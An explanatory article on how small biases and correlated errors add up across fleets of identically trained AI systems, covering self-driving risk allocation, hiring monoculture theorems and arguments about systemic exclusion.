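# Aggregate harms from fleets of identically trained AI agents

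## How small biases and shared choices add up

Aggregate harm is the total harm that many copies of one AI system do to a population through their decisions. It can be large even when each decision looks ordinary. A driving system may brake slightly late for some pedestrians, or a hiring program may rank one kind of applicant slightly lower, and the effect is visible only in the number of people hurt or hired. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied parts of the problem, and they disagree on whether running the same system everywhere makes it worse.

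### Policies, fleets and copies

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent perceives to what it does. The textbook section *Decision Processes* treats it as a function that gives an action for each state the agent can be in. An agent with two states and two actions has only four possible policies, which are easy to list. A driving system or a chatbot meets far too many states to list an action for each, so engineers train a neural network whose numerical weights serve as the rule.

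A fleet is all the deployed copies of one policy. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). A chatbot is also a fleet, because the same weights serve many conversations at once. OpenAI counted more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Companies often run several versions side by side, so these figures are upper limits on the size of any one fleet.

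Two copies of a model choose alike because they are the same function. Given the same input and the same random numbers, they return the same output, including any mistakes, without communicating. In practice they rarely get the same input. One car may meet a cyclist in rain while another meets one at noon, and one user's chatbot may have forty earlier messages in its context (the text the model takes into account) while another's has none. Language models also add chance on purpose. The network assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one, with a setting called temperature that controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely piece. This makes the copies less similar but does not remove the similarity. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave copies of a small open model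 two-choice questions. When they raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.85 to 0.54.

Correlated choices tend to be right or wrong together because they come from the same or similar policies. The correlation is 0 when one copy's error leaves the chance of another's unchanged, and 1 when the copies always err together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) uses "algorithmic monoculture" for the state in which one algorithm makes all decisions of a certain type, and "polyculture" for the state in which different algorithms make them. The terms come from farming, where a single crop species can fail all at once. Most real markets lie between the two, with many decision-makers using similar systems, and writers usually extend "monoculture" to cover them.

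### Repetition

The simplest way for harm to add up needs no correlation at all. If a policy has a per-decision bias, a small difference in how it treats two groups or two options, then

extra harm = number of decisions × difference in error rate × severity

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulators' data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Suppose, purely for illustration, that each ride includes one crossing where the car must yield, that half the pedestrians belong to a group for which the policy errs one extra time in 100,000 crossings, and that one error in ten injures somebody. The fleet would then make between seven and eight extra errors a month and cause about nine extra injuries a year. A fleet five times the size, running the same policy, would cause about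 46 extra injuries a year.

The stakes for each person can be much smaller than an injury. If a billion people each ask a chatbot for one product recommendation a month, and the policy favors one brand by a tenth of a percentage point, a million recommendations a month change. Each change is trivial to the person who gets the recommendation, but together they matter to the rival brand.

Correlation doesn't affect this calculation, because expected values add whether or not the things being summed depend on each other. Thousands of human drivers with the same gap in their yielding would injure as many extra people on average as thousands of copies of one policy. Repetition is therefore a reason to care about small gaps when the number of decisions is large, but it isn't by itself a reason to avoid sharing a policy.

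Sharing a policy does affect how far actual outcomes stray from the expected one, though, because it correlates the deciders' biases. Suppose 10,000 separate deciders each lean one percentage point for or against some group, and a separate coin toss sets the direction for each. Their leanings nearly cancel, leaving a typical net tilt of about 0.01 points. If all 10,000 run one policy, a single toss sets the direction for all of them, and the net tilt is a full point one way or the other. The expected tilt is zero in both cases.

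Inspecting a single decision cannot reveal a repeated bias. Suppose a policy errs in 2.0% of cases for one group, and an inspector wants to know whether its error rate for a second group is 2.0% or 2.1%. An error looks the same at either rate. An inspector who starts at even odds and sees one error should assign about 51% probability to the higher rate. After one correct decision instead, that probability should be slightly under 50%. Re-running the case with only the person's group changed may not help either, since the output can stay the same in 999 cases out of 1,000. The bias is a difference between rates, and measuring such a small difference requires pooling many decisions, often a very large number.

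### Shared error

Take N deciders, each with error rate p, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Score an error as 1 and a correct decision as 0. Each score has variance p(1−p), and each pair of scores has covariance r × p(1−p). The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N−1) covariances. Dividing by N² turns the total into an average:

variance of the average error = p(1−p)/N × (1 + (N−1)r)

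*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) both work through these steps for repeated answers from language models. Kish proposed the factor in the last bracket in 1965 for surveys that interview several people from each neighborhood, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Neighbors resemble each other, so the tenth interview on a street adds less information than the first.

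The formula yields a handy summary, the effective number of deciders: how many independent deciders would have an average error that varies just as much. Call that number n. Independent deciders have variance p(1−p)/n, so setting this equal to the variance of the correlated group and canceling p(1−p) leaves

n = N / (1 + (N−1)r)

If we divide the numerator and denominator by N, the denominator approaches r as N grows, so n approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, a million deciders average out no better than ten independent ones would.

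As an illustration, let 1,000 deciders make one decision a day each, with an error rate of 1%.

| Correlation r | Expected errors a day | Standard deviation of daily errors | Effective number of deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 70.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

The second column is the same in every row, but the timing of the errors changes. With no correlation, nearly every day has between 4 and 16 errors. With perfect correlation, 99 days in 100 have none and the other day has a thousand. Whether bunched errors are worse depends on the kind of harm. A hospital with room for 20 casualties a day can handle ten every day but not a thousand at once, whereas a thousand small overcharges add up to the same total whenever they occur.

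Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.70 among ten agents running the same small model, which is high enough to matter because it makes the ten worth roughly 1.4 independent forecasters.

The effective number describes how much an average varies, not how good a group's verdict is. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a group whose members all copy one common answer with probability r and answer independently the rest of the time. Every pair then has correlation r, yet a majority vote keeps the full benefit of numbers whenever the copying does not happen. Suppose, using figures that are not from the paper, that each decider is right 60% of the time and r is 0.2. The effective number can then never exceed 5. Five independent deciders voting by majority would be right about 68% of the time, but a very large group of the partial copiers would be right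 about 92% of the time. Two groups with the same r can therefore do different amounts of damage, depending on how the correlation arises.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that any claim of correlation needs a baseline, which is the rate of shared outcomes one would expect from deciders who work separately. The usual baseline considers only accuracy. On that basis, two deciders who are each right 90% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of cases. But if a fifth of the cases are so hard that anyone gets them right only half the time, and the rest are so easy that nobody misses, each decider is still right 90% of the time, yet the two match on 90% of cases, with a correlation of 0.44. They have nothing in common except the questions. Fog has the same effect on drivers, causing many of them to make errors at once even though they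 drive independently. Such errors can still overwhelm a hospital, but replacing one shared policy with many separate ones would not spread them out, so only the correlation above a sensible baseline counts as a harm of sharing a policy.

### Concentration on the same person

Harms can be counted by the people affected as well as by the number of errors. Suppose 10,000 people all apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects 40% of them, for a total of 40,000 rejections. If the employers screen independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000, so about one applicant is rejected everywhere. If the employers all run copies of one screening program on the same application, they reject the same 4,000 people and accept the same 6,000.

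The 4,000 applicants experienced systemic rejection, which means that every decision-maker they applied to turned them down. This can be common even when screeners share only some of their decisions. If all ten screeners copy a common verdict for one applicant in five and judge the rest independently, about 8% of applicants are rejected everywhere, some 800 times the figure if every decision were independent.

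Hedden and Raghavan raise a good objection to this kind of arithmetic, though it doesn't apply everywhere. The example holds the rejection rate fixed but lets the number of people hired vary. In the independent version, 9,999 applicants get at least one offer, but if there are only 6,000 jobs, 4,000 people go without under either arrangement. When the numbers of jobs and candidates are both fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who ends up jobless but not how many. The 40% figure still holds where one person's success doesn't take a place from someone else, such as when deciding whether to accept an identity document as genuine. For hiring, it overstates the effect, possibly by a lot.

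### Crowding

Some choices are harmful only when many copies make them at once. For example, a side street might have room for 200 extra cars an hour and save each of them five minutes. If navigation software sends 200 cars that way, it saves 1,000 minutes in total. If 1,000 cars running copies of the same policy take the detour and the street jams, delaying each car by 20 minutes, the total loss is 20,000 minutes. Each copy read the map correctly, and its choice would have been right if the others had gone elsewhere.

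Shared errors can also do more harm than independent ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that take their fertilizer doses from machine learning systems, with an external cost that rises as the square of the total imbalance across farms. For example, 100 farms might each be off by one sack. If each farm is independently and equally likely to use a sack too many or too few, the errors mostly cancel and the squared total averages 100. If all 100 farms make the same error, the total is 100 sacks and its square is 10,000. This hundredfold difference is again the factor 1 + (N−1)r, with N = 100 and r = 1.

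Agents that share a policy do not have to crowd onto the same option. Designers could have each car take the side street with probability one in five, and about 200 of the 1,000 would go. Language models seem unlikely to spread out like this unprompted. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which human players learned to make different choices from one another when the payoffs rewarded it, while language models' choices stayed about as similar as before. The environment can cause some of the spreading instead. In the paper's own freight market, where prices, capacities and ratings respond to what the agents do, the models' choices were extremely alike on the first day, but how long that lasted depended on the market's institutions.

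### With the group bias removed

If engineers removed every difference in how a policy treats one group and another, the group harm from repetition would disappear, because the difference in error rate would be zero. A bias toward one product or answer could still be repeated a billion times. Shared error, concentration and crowding would also remain, because none of their formulas includes a group, so a fairness audit that compares groups can find no problem while all three persist. For example, a screening program that rejects exactly 40% of every group still rejects the same individuals at all ten employers. Hedden and Raghavan report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues for this reason that the harms of monoculture do not reduce to discrimination.

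### Three views

One view holds that a fleet's policy must be judged by its total effect on a population, because a standard suited to one driver or one recruiter will allow gaps that matter at scale. Another holds that sharing a decision rule is itself harmful, however accurate the rule is. Kleinberg and Raghavan put this view in economic terms in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their argument as saying that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. A third view holds that one shared policy is safer and easier to correct than many separate deciders. Hedden and Raghavan offer part of the case for this, noting that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes trace back to a single algorithm.

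The three disagree about whether correlation makes a given number of errors more harmful, and about how much of the correlation in real deployments goes beyond what separate deciders would show. They also disagree about what to compare a fleet with, since the separate deciders it replaces may be worse, and about whether anyone will notice a shared fault and fix it.

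## The view that a fleet's policy must be judged as a whole

In the 2010s much of the debate about the ethics of self-driving cars concerned one kind of crash. A car's brakes fail with five pedestrians ahead, and it can miss them only by hitting a barrier and killing its passenger. The scenario adapts the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot's 1967 thought experiment about a runaway tram heading for five people. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) polled the public and found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good. The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, collected some 40 million answers to similar dilemmas, according to *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020).

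Critics replied that such crashes almost never happen. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, went further and argued that the car should brake in a straight line, which is always less risky than swerving given the car's limited information and how tires grip the road. Even if that is right, it only applies to the last second before a crash. It doesn't settle how fast the car should approach a crosswalk or how much room it should leave a cyclist, which are decisions the car makes constantly.

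### Driving as risk management

In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) proposed studying these everyday choices instead. In formal risk analysis, the risk of a bad event is its magnitude multiplied by its probability. A car can add up the risks of each maneuver and compare the totals. Goodall takes an example from a Google patent, in which a car is stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic signal and could move into the left lane for a better view. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so it adds 1 to the risk of moving. A collision from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, so it adds 3. The other risks bring the total to 8 if the car has no right turn planned, so moving makes sense only if the better view is worth more than 8.

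These magnitudes are only examples, but they show that setting them is a moral choice. Suppose an engineer halved the figure for the pedestrian. The penalty for moving would fall from 8 to 7.5, which would change the car's decision only when the value of the view fell between those two figures. Such cases would be rare, but across a whole fleet, cars would pull out slightly more often when pedestrians were nearby, and eventually they would hit more of them.

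*Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, makes a related case for studying mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with poor visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. Himmelreich thinks these situations matter because of their scale and because they demand specific answers. Software must be given a speed for approaching a crosswalk, while a driving instructor can tell a pupil to approach it carefully.

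### The statistical trolley problem

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan connect everyday driving to the trolley debate. They begin with a principle everyone agrees on, that self-driving cars should save lives. Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles accordingly allows licensing only if the vehicles cause less harm than human drivers. Meeting that goal means designing cars to avoid crashes, but the goal gives no guidance on choosing between harms when a car cannot avoid them all.

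Awad and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, explain why this is a problem even if no car ever faces a trolley dilemma. A car in a middle lane may have a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other. Moving away from the truck makes its passengers slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. Almost every such pass ends without injury. Over millions of miles and billions of decisions, these small shifts in risk add up to deaths, and the car's usual position in the lane affects how many of the dead are cyclists. Awad and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

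Their example compares two programs. Conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, while Program B kills one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both cut total deaths from 100 to 20, so a regulator who looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer either.

Lane position shows how such a difference can arise. The risks below are invented, and apply to a hypothetical fleet of a million cars that makes five billion passes a year between a truck and a cyclist, or about 14 per car per day.

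| Position in lane | Occupant deaths per billion passes | Cyclist deaths per billion passes | Occupant deaths a year | Cyclist deaths a year | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm toward the truck | 7 | 2 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Center | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 cm toward the cyclist | 2 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

A driving examiner would pass a car in any of these positions. Moving from the center toward the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk on one pass by two in a billion, which is far too little to complain about. Across the fleet, however, ten more cyclists and ten fewer occupants die each year, and the total stays at 40. The case for judging the whole policy is that every decision is defensible under either policy, but different people die under each, and someone can choose between them.

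Bonnefon and colleagues chose bull bars as their precedent. A bull bar is a rigid frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it in a collision, typically with an animal, but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. It is seldom possible to tell from a single crash whether the victim would have lived without the bar, so regulators acted on injury statistics. The comparison is a good one, but software is harder to regulate this way. An analyst can compare vehicles with and without the bar, whereas a lane-keeping tendency is invisible from outside and may change with the next update. A European Commission expert group addressed this in its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, by applying its safety standard to each new model or update, so a company could not meet the standard with a good average across all its cars.

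### A million drivers and one developer

A million human drivers who all kept 20 centimeters closer to cyclists would cause the same ten extra cyclist deaths a year. At 14 passes a day, a driver makes about 250,000 passes in fifty years, and over that time the habit has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a cyclist who would otherwise have lived. Nearly all these drivers would never see any harm from it. One driver who gave up the habit would make almost no difference to the total, whereas a developer can change how all million cars pass cyclists with one update.

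Developers also have more time to decide than drivers do. A driver who flinches away from a truck has a fraction of a second and acts on instinct. Goodall points out that an automated car instead follows logic encoded in software, sometimes years before the crash. The developer can first run simulations, ask for advice and look at earlier results. It therefore makes sense to hold the developer responsible for the pattern of decisions, even if nobody would blame a driver for any one of them.

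The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu argues that a choice repeated across a fleet can amount to discrimination. *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu 2018) discusses a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A rule that minimizes harm selects the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. One driver could defend that choice, but when every car follows the rule, it shifts risk onto all motorcyclists who protect themselves by wearing helmets. Liu makes the same point about a driver who steers toward an elderly woman to spare somebody else. The driver might have acceptable reasons, but a rule that repeatedly allocated risk that way would systematically discriminate by age and sex.

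Liu adds that this can happen even if cars run different code, because learning systems with similar goals and constraints may converge on similar behavior. Splitting the market among several developers might therefore not remove the pattern. Liu's examples are weaker as predictions, because they concern rare emergencies, and a car that only braked, as Davnall recommends, would never apply such rules. The reasoning applies better to lane position and following distance, where a car must follow some rule on every trip. In Goodall's example, if cars keep further back from heavy vehicles because those do more damage in a crash, a growing share of the cars' own crashes will involve small, cheap cars, which poorer people may be more likely to own.

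### Whether a rule binds each car or the whole fleet

A simple safety rule can be ambiguous once many cars follow it. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that when only one person can be saved with certainty, a car should "save the one in the car." *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) works out what this rule would mean for two cars at once.

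In their example, four pedestrians are stranded on a highway, and two cars are heading toward them too fast to stop. Each car can go straight, pull left, or pull right into a bus. Hitting the bus would certainly kill the car's passengers and some people on the bus. If both cars go straight or both pull left, the pedestrians die. If one goes straight and the other pulls left, the cars collide and the passengers in both die.

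Suppose both cars are Mercedes and follow von Hugo's rule. If the rule applies to each car separately, neither is allowed to hit a bus. Each is still allowed to go straight or pull left, because the result of either move depends on the other car and so neither move is certain to kill the car's own passengers. The rule therefore permits the collision, which kills everybody the rule was supposed to protect. If the rule applies to the two cars jointly, it forbids the collision, and the pedestrians are certain to die.

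Naumov and Yew think von Hugo was considering each car separately, because a joint rule might sacrifice a passenger in one Mercedes to save two in another. Mercedes later retracted the policy, saying that German law does not permit a decision in favor of one person and against another.

Repetition creates a similar gap even without an emergency. Suppose a regulator forbids any pass that exposes a cyclist to more than a 1 in 100 million risk of death. Every position in the table complies, including the one that kills 30 cyclists a year. A limit on cyclist deaths across the whole fleet could exclude that position. But that limit alone would let a car drive recklessly at one cyclist as long as the fleet's total stayed low. The view works best if the test of the whole policy is added to the ordinary duties that each car owes to the people around it.

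### Intention and foresight

It is hard to believe that developers neither intend nor foresee these patterns in lane position, though they might say so. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe another Google patent, in which a car moves away from a large object such as a truck even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other side. The inventors plainly saw the trade-off, whether or not they ever added up its effects across a fleet.

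The answer is more plausible when a car learns its bias from data. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warn that an algorithm can pick up correlations with a pedestrian's age, gender or health and expose some people to more risk as a result. A car might have the same effect if it detects some pedestrians less reliably than others. A developer may not know about such a pattern at launch, but it holds the fleet's driving records and can check them. If it finds a pattern and keeps the policy, it does so deliberately.

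Honest ignorance lasts longer when evidence builds up slowly. The Commission's experts warned in 2020 that it might take decades to collect conclusive injury and death rates, partly because so few automated cars were on the road. They recommended tracking near-collisions as well.

This reply is stronger in ethics than in law. Liu notes that US courts have rejected discrimination claims under the Constitution for lack of discriminatory intent, and that an AI system does not intend anything. A company can also defend each decision as part of a policy to reduce overall harm. Some US statutes, including employment law, cover unintended effects, but it isn't obvious that any would apply to how much space a car leaves beside a cyclist.

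### No agreed rule for sharing risk

A more difficult objection is that nobody has agreed how to share risk on the road, so a developer has no correct pattern to aim for. Krügel and Uhl's own experiment gives this some support. They asked 1,807 people in Germany to slide a self-driving car left or right between two other road users. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by about two of the slider's 99 steps for each extra passenger. They did much the same when they imagined themselves riding in the self-driving car. A lone cyclist got barely more room than a car with one occupant, and people moved the self-driving car closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the vehicle on the other side increased. The Commission's experts, by contrast,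 would let cars give cyclists extra space to correct for their vulnerability.

However, a developer cannot wait for agreement before choosing, because the car has to be somewhere in the lane. Keeping to the center is also a way of sharing risk, and in the table 20 cyclists a year die under that policy.

The disagreement is also only partial. The Commission's experts propose that no category of road user should face more risk than under conventional driving, and that developers should reduce large disparities in harm relative to time spent on the road. Programs A and B both pass the first test, since even B kills 19 cyclists, compared with 20 killed by conventional cars. Program B does badly on the second because cyclists make up 95% of its deaths but far less than 95% of traffic on an ordinary road.

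Breaking the table's tie at 40 deaths requires a criterion other than the number of deaths. Goodall borrows seven questions about risk from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it and whether they had a say in it. The occupants chose the ride and get where they are going. The cyclist neither chose the ride nor benefits from it, which is a reason to prefer the center. But this doesn't settle how many extra occupant deaths would be acceptable for moving still further from the cyclist. Himmelreich holds that trolley cases treat a political problem as a moral one, and the problem here also seems political. Legislators already set speed limits without a settled theory of how to weigh lives against travel time, and they could set limits for a fleet similarly, provided the developer tells them what its policy does.

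## The view that sharing one decision rule does harm of its own

Critics of algorithmic monoculture think an industry can do harm by adopting a single screening program, even one that treats every group alike and chooses better candidates than the recruiters it replaces. In their view, the harm comes from everyone using the same program.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions in ordinary conditions, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. The more common worry is about shocks, as when every bank relies on similar credit models and they all fail in the same recession.

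### Two firms hiring from one pool

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. A firm can use either a private evaluator, who ranks the candidates with some error and independently of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that makes fewer errors but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

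Suppose candidate A is worth 100, B 50 and C nothing. Errors in ranking them follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Here each wrong pair halves the probability.

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Chance | Runner-up's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8 in 21 | 50 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4 in 21 | 0 |
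| B, A, C | 1 | 4 in 21 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2 in 21 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 in 21 | 100 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1 in 21 | 50 |

The firm that hires first gets a candidate worth 71.4 on average. If the second firm uses the same ranking, it has to take the runner-up, who is worth 50 on average. If it uses its own evaluator, who is no more accurate, it gets a candidate worth 52.7.

The difference comes entirely from cases where the two evaluators have different favorites, which happens 57% of the time. In those cases the second firm's own favorite is still available and is worth 60.7 on average, while the runner-up on the first firm's list is worth 56.0. When the evaluators agree on a favorite, the second firm gets a second choice whichever list it uses, so it gains nothing from having its own list.

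### The theorem

Suppose the algorithm is slightly better than the evaluators, so that each pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2.2 instead of 2. It gets the whole order right 41% of the time, compared with 38% for an evaluator. The table gives a firm's expected value before it knows which firm will hire first.

| | Rival uses an evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
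| Firm uses an evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 61.9 each. They would have got 62.1 each if neither had adopted it. A firm that went back to using only its evaluator while its rival kept the algorithm would do worse still.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly and the trip takes 65 minutes. Then the city builds an instant shortcut that lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, which is less than a wide one, so every driver uses the shortcut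 and the trip now takes 80 minutes. Similarly, each firm has reason to use the algorithm, but both end up worse off when they both use it.

The theorem covers any level of evaluator accuracy. For each one, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt regardless of what the other did, even though their hires would have been better on average if both had kept their evaluators. It requires two conditions:

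- *Preference for the first position.* When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is worth more on average than its second. In the example these values are 60.7 and 56.0.
- *Preference for weaker competition.* The firm hiring second does better when the first firm's ranking was less accurate, because a good candidate is more likely to remain. In the example, a firm with an evaluator gets 52.7 when it hires after another evaluator and 51.3 when it hires after the algorithm.

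The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator. As the algorithm gradually improves, that firm reaches a point where it is indifferent between the two. At that point, the total value when both firms use the algorithm equals the value a firm would get from an evaluator when hiring first, plus the value it would get from an evaluator when hiring second, after a rival that uses the algorithm. By the second condition, an evaluator hiring second does better after another evaluator than after the algorithm, so the total would be higher if both firms used evaluators. A tiny further improvement makes the algorithm strictly better for each firm, while the total stays below what it would be if both used evaluators.

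### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem shows that at least one better algorithm does harm, not that all of them do. In the example, harm occurs only when the algorithm gets the whole order right between 40.4% and 41.8% of the time, and the loss is always below 1%. Below that range, it would not be in both firms' interest to use the algorithm. Above it, hiring would improve even if both did. An algorithm far more accurate than the people it replaces would therefore not cause this particular problem.

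Whether sharing does harm also depends on how evaluators make mistakes. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved them for errors that follow a bell curve or the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, but only with three candidates. With 15 candidates and Laplace errors, they found a case in which a firm does better using its competitor's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, a ranking is a series of draws, each from the candidates who remain. The runner-up is already a fresh draw, so it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking or use separate ones.

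The example also assumes that private evaluators make independent mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan call this implausible, since hiring managers share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates. If the second firm's evaluator copied the first one's ranking just one time in ten, the advantage of using evaluators would disappear.

It also matters whether the firms know the order of hiring. In the theorem, they choose their methods before they know who will go first. If the second firm in the example knew its place, and that its rival was using the algorithm, it would keep its own evaluator and get 51.3 instead of 50. The two hires would then be worth about 125 in total, compared with about 124 when both firms use evaluators or both use the algorithm. This mixture is the best arrangement, and firms that know the order choose it without any regulation. Kleinberg and Raghavan also computed the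 best choices for five firms hiring in a known order. When the algorithm was slightly more accurate than the evaluators, only the first firm used it.

Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that share a ranking and decide at the same time whom to interview. They find that results can improve drastically when firms treat the algorithm's output as information and choose strategically, instead of just following its recommendation.

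The known losses are mostly small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms where the average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They left open how large the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed that for any number of firms, the best possible total is at most twice what firms get when each chooses for itself. This assumes that rankings are at least as likely to put a pair of candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If the right order could be half as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises from two to five. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

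A limit of two still allows half the value to be lost, but in the case that comes closest to it, firms choose between two shared rankings. One always finds the best candidate but gives no information about the others, while the other would have led the firms to the two best candidates. The firms lose value because they choose the wrong shared ranking, so the case provides little evidence about the harm of sharing itself.

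The theorem also applies only to choices that use something up. A firm that hires a candidate removes that person from the pool, so the next firm has to look further down the list. A car that yields to a pedestrian takes nothing away from the next car, so if sharing a driving policy does harm, it must be for another reason.

### Options that nobody tries again

Sharing a decision rule can also stop people from learning, even when they aren't competing for anything. Suppose a new restaurant is better than its rival, but its first few customers have a bad evening. If everyone follows the same recommendations, which draw on the same reviews, nobody may go there again. If there were ten separate groups of customers, each relying on its own reviews, some groups would probably have better luck and keep going.

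Hedden and Raghavan think critics have mostly exaggerated the dangers of monoculture, but they consider this perhaps the most compelling objection. They model people who each choose between two options with unknown success rates and always pick the one with the better record so far. Given enough time, separate groups are more likely than one group with shared records to gather the evidence that identifies the better option. The harm comes from sharing information rather than sharing a ranking, although a single recommendation system usually shares both.

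According to the paper, the remedy is fairly easy. Most large platforms already experiment by showing some results they don't expect to be best. Even without this, a little randomness or variety in what people choose can provide enough exploration.

### Arbitrary rules at scale

In 2022, Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made an argument about the people whom a shared rule rejects. Unlike the arguments so far, which concern the average quality of decisions, theirs applies even if that average improves.

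Creel and Hellman begin with a hiring manager who only interviews people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but they doubt that it wrongs the people it excludes. On their analysis, a rule is arbitrary if it serves the employer's aims badly, and employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently. Applicants may have complaints other than arbitrariness. An employer who announces one set of criteria and applies another may break a promise. Rejecting people for their race wrongs them even if race predicts something the employer wants, so arbitrariness isn't what makes it wrong.

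If every employer in a sector uses a program that contains the shoelace rule, however, someone without purple shoelaces loses access to a whole area of work. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, because it is objectionable under many moral theories, including those concerned with personal freedom and those concerned with the worst off. An arbitrary rule has no justification. A rule that predicts good work benefits employers, but even that may not justify the exclusion if it is severe enough, so the argument also applies to accurate programs.

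Real programs can pick up shoelace rules by accident. Creel and Hellman describe software that seemed to detect pneumonia in lung scans but had learned to recognize the word "PORTABLE," which appeared on images from the scanner in the ambulance. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. A single hospital using such a program has a local problem, but if several developers train on the same data, all their programs may learn the same false clue, even though none copied another. *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion* (Creel, 2025) contrasts this with human error, which typically varies from one person to the next.

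The earlier objection about a fixed number of jobs applies here too. Hedden and Raghavan show that using separate programs need not even spread unemployment among different people from year to year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B is left without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is again left without a job. A single shared ranking with a different bottom candidate each year would at least have changed who was unemployed. Creel and Hellman's argument is therefore strongest where a shared rule keeps rejecting the same people for years and where one person's success doesn't take a place from somebody else.

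### Separate models

An obvious remedy is for employers to use different models. If a model trained on a random dataset has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular person, five models trained on five independent datasets would all reject that person only 0.03% of the time. But few industries have five independent datasets, so *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines what developers can do with a single dataset.

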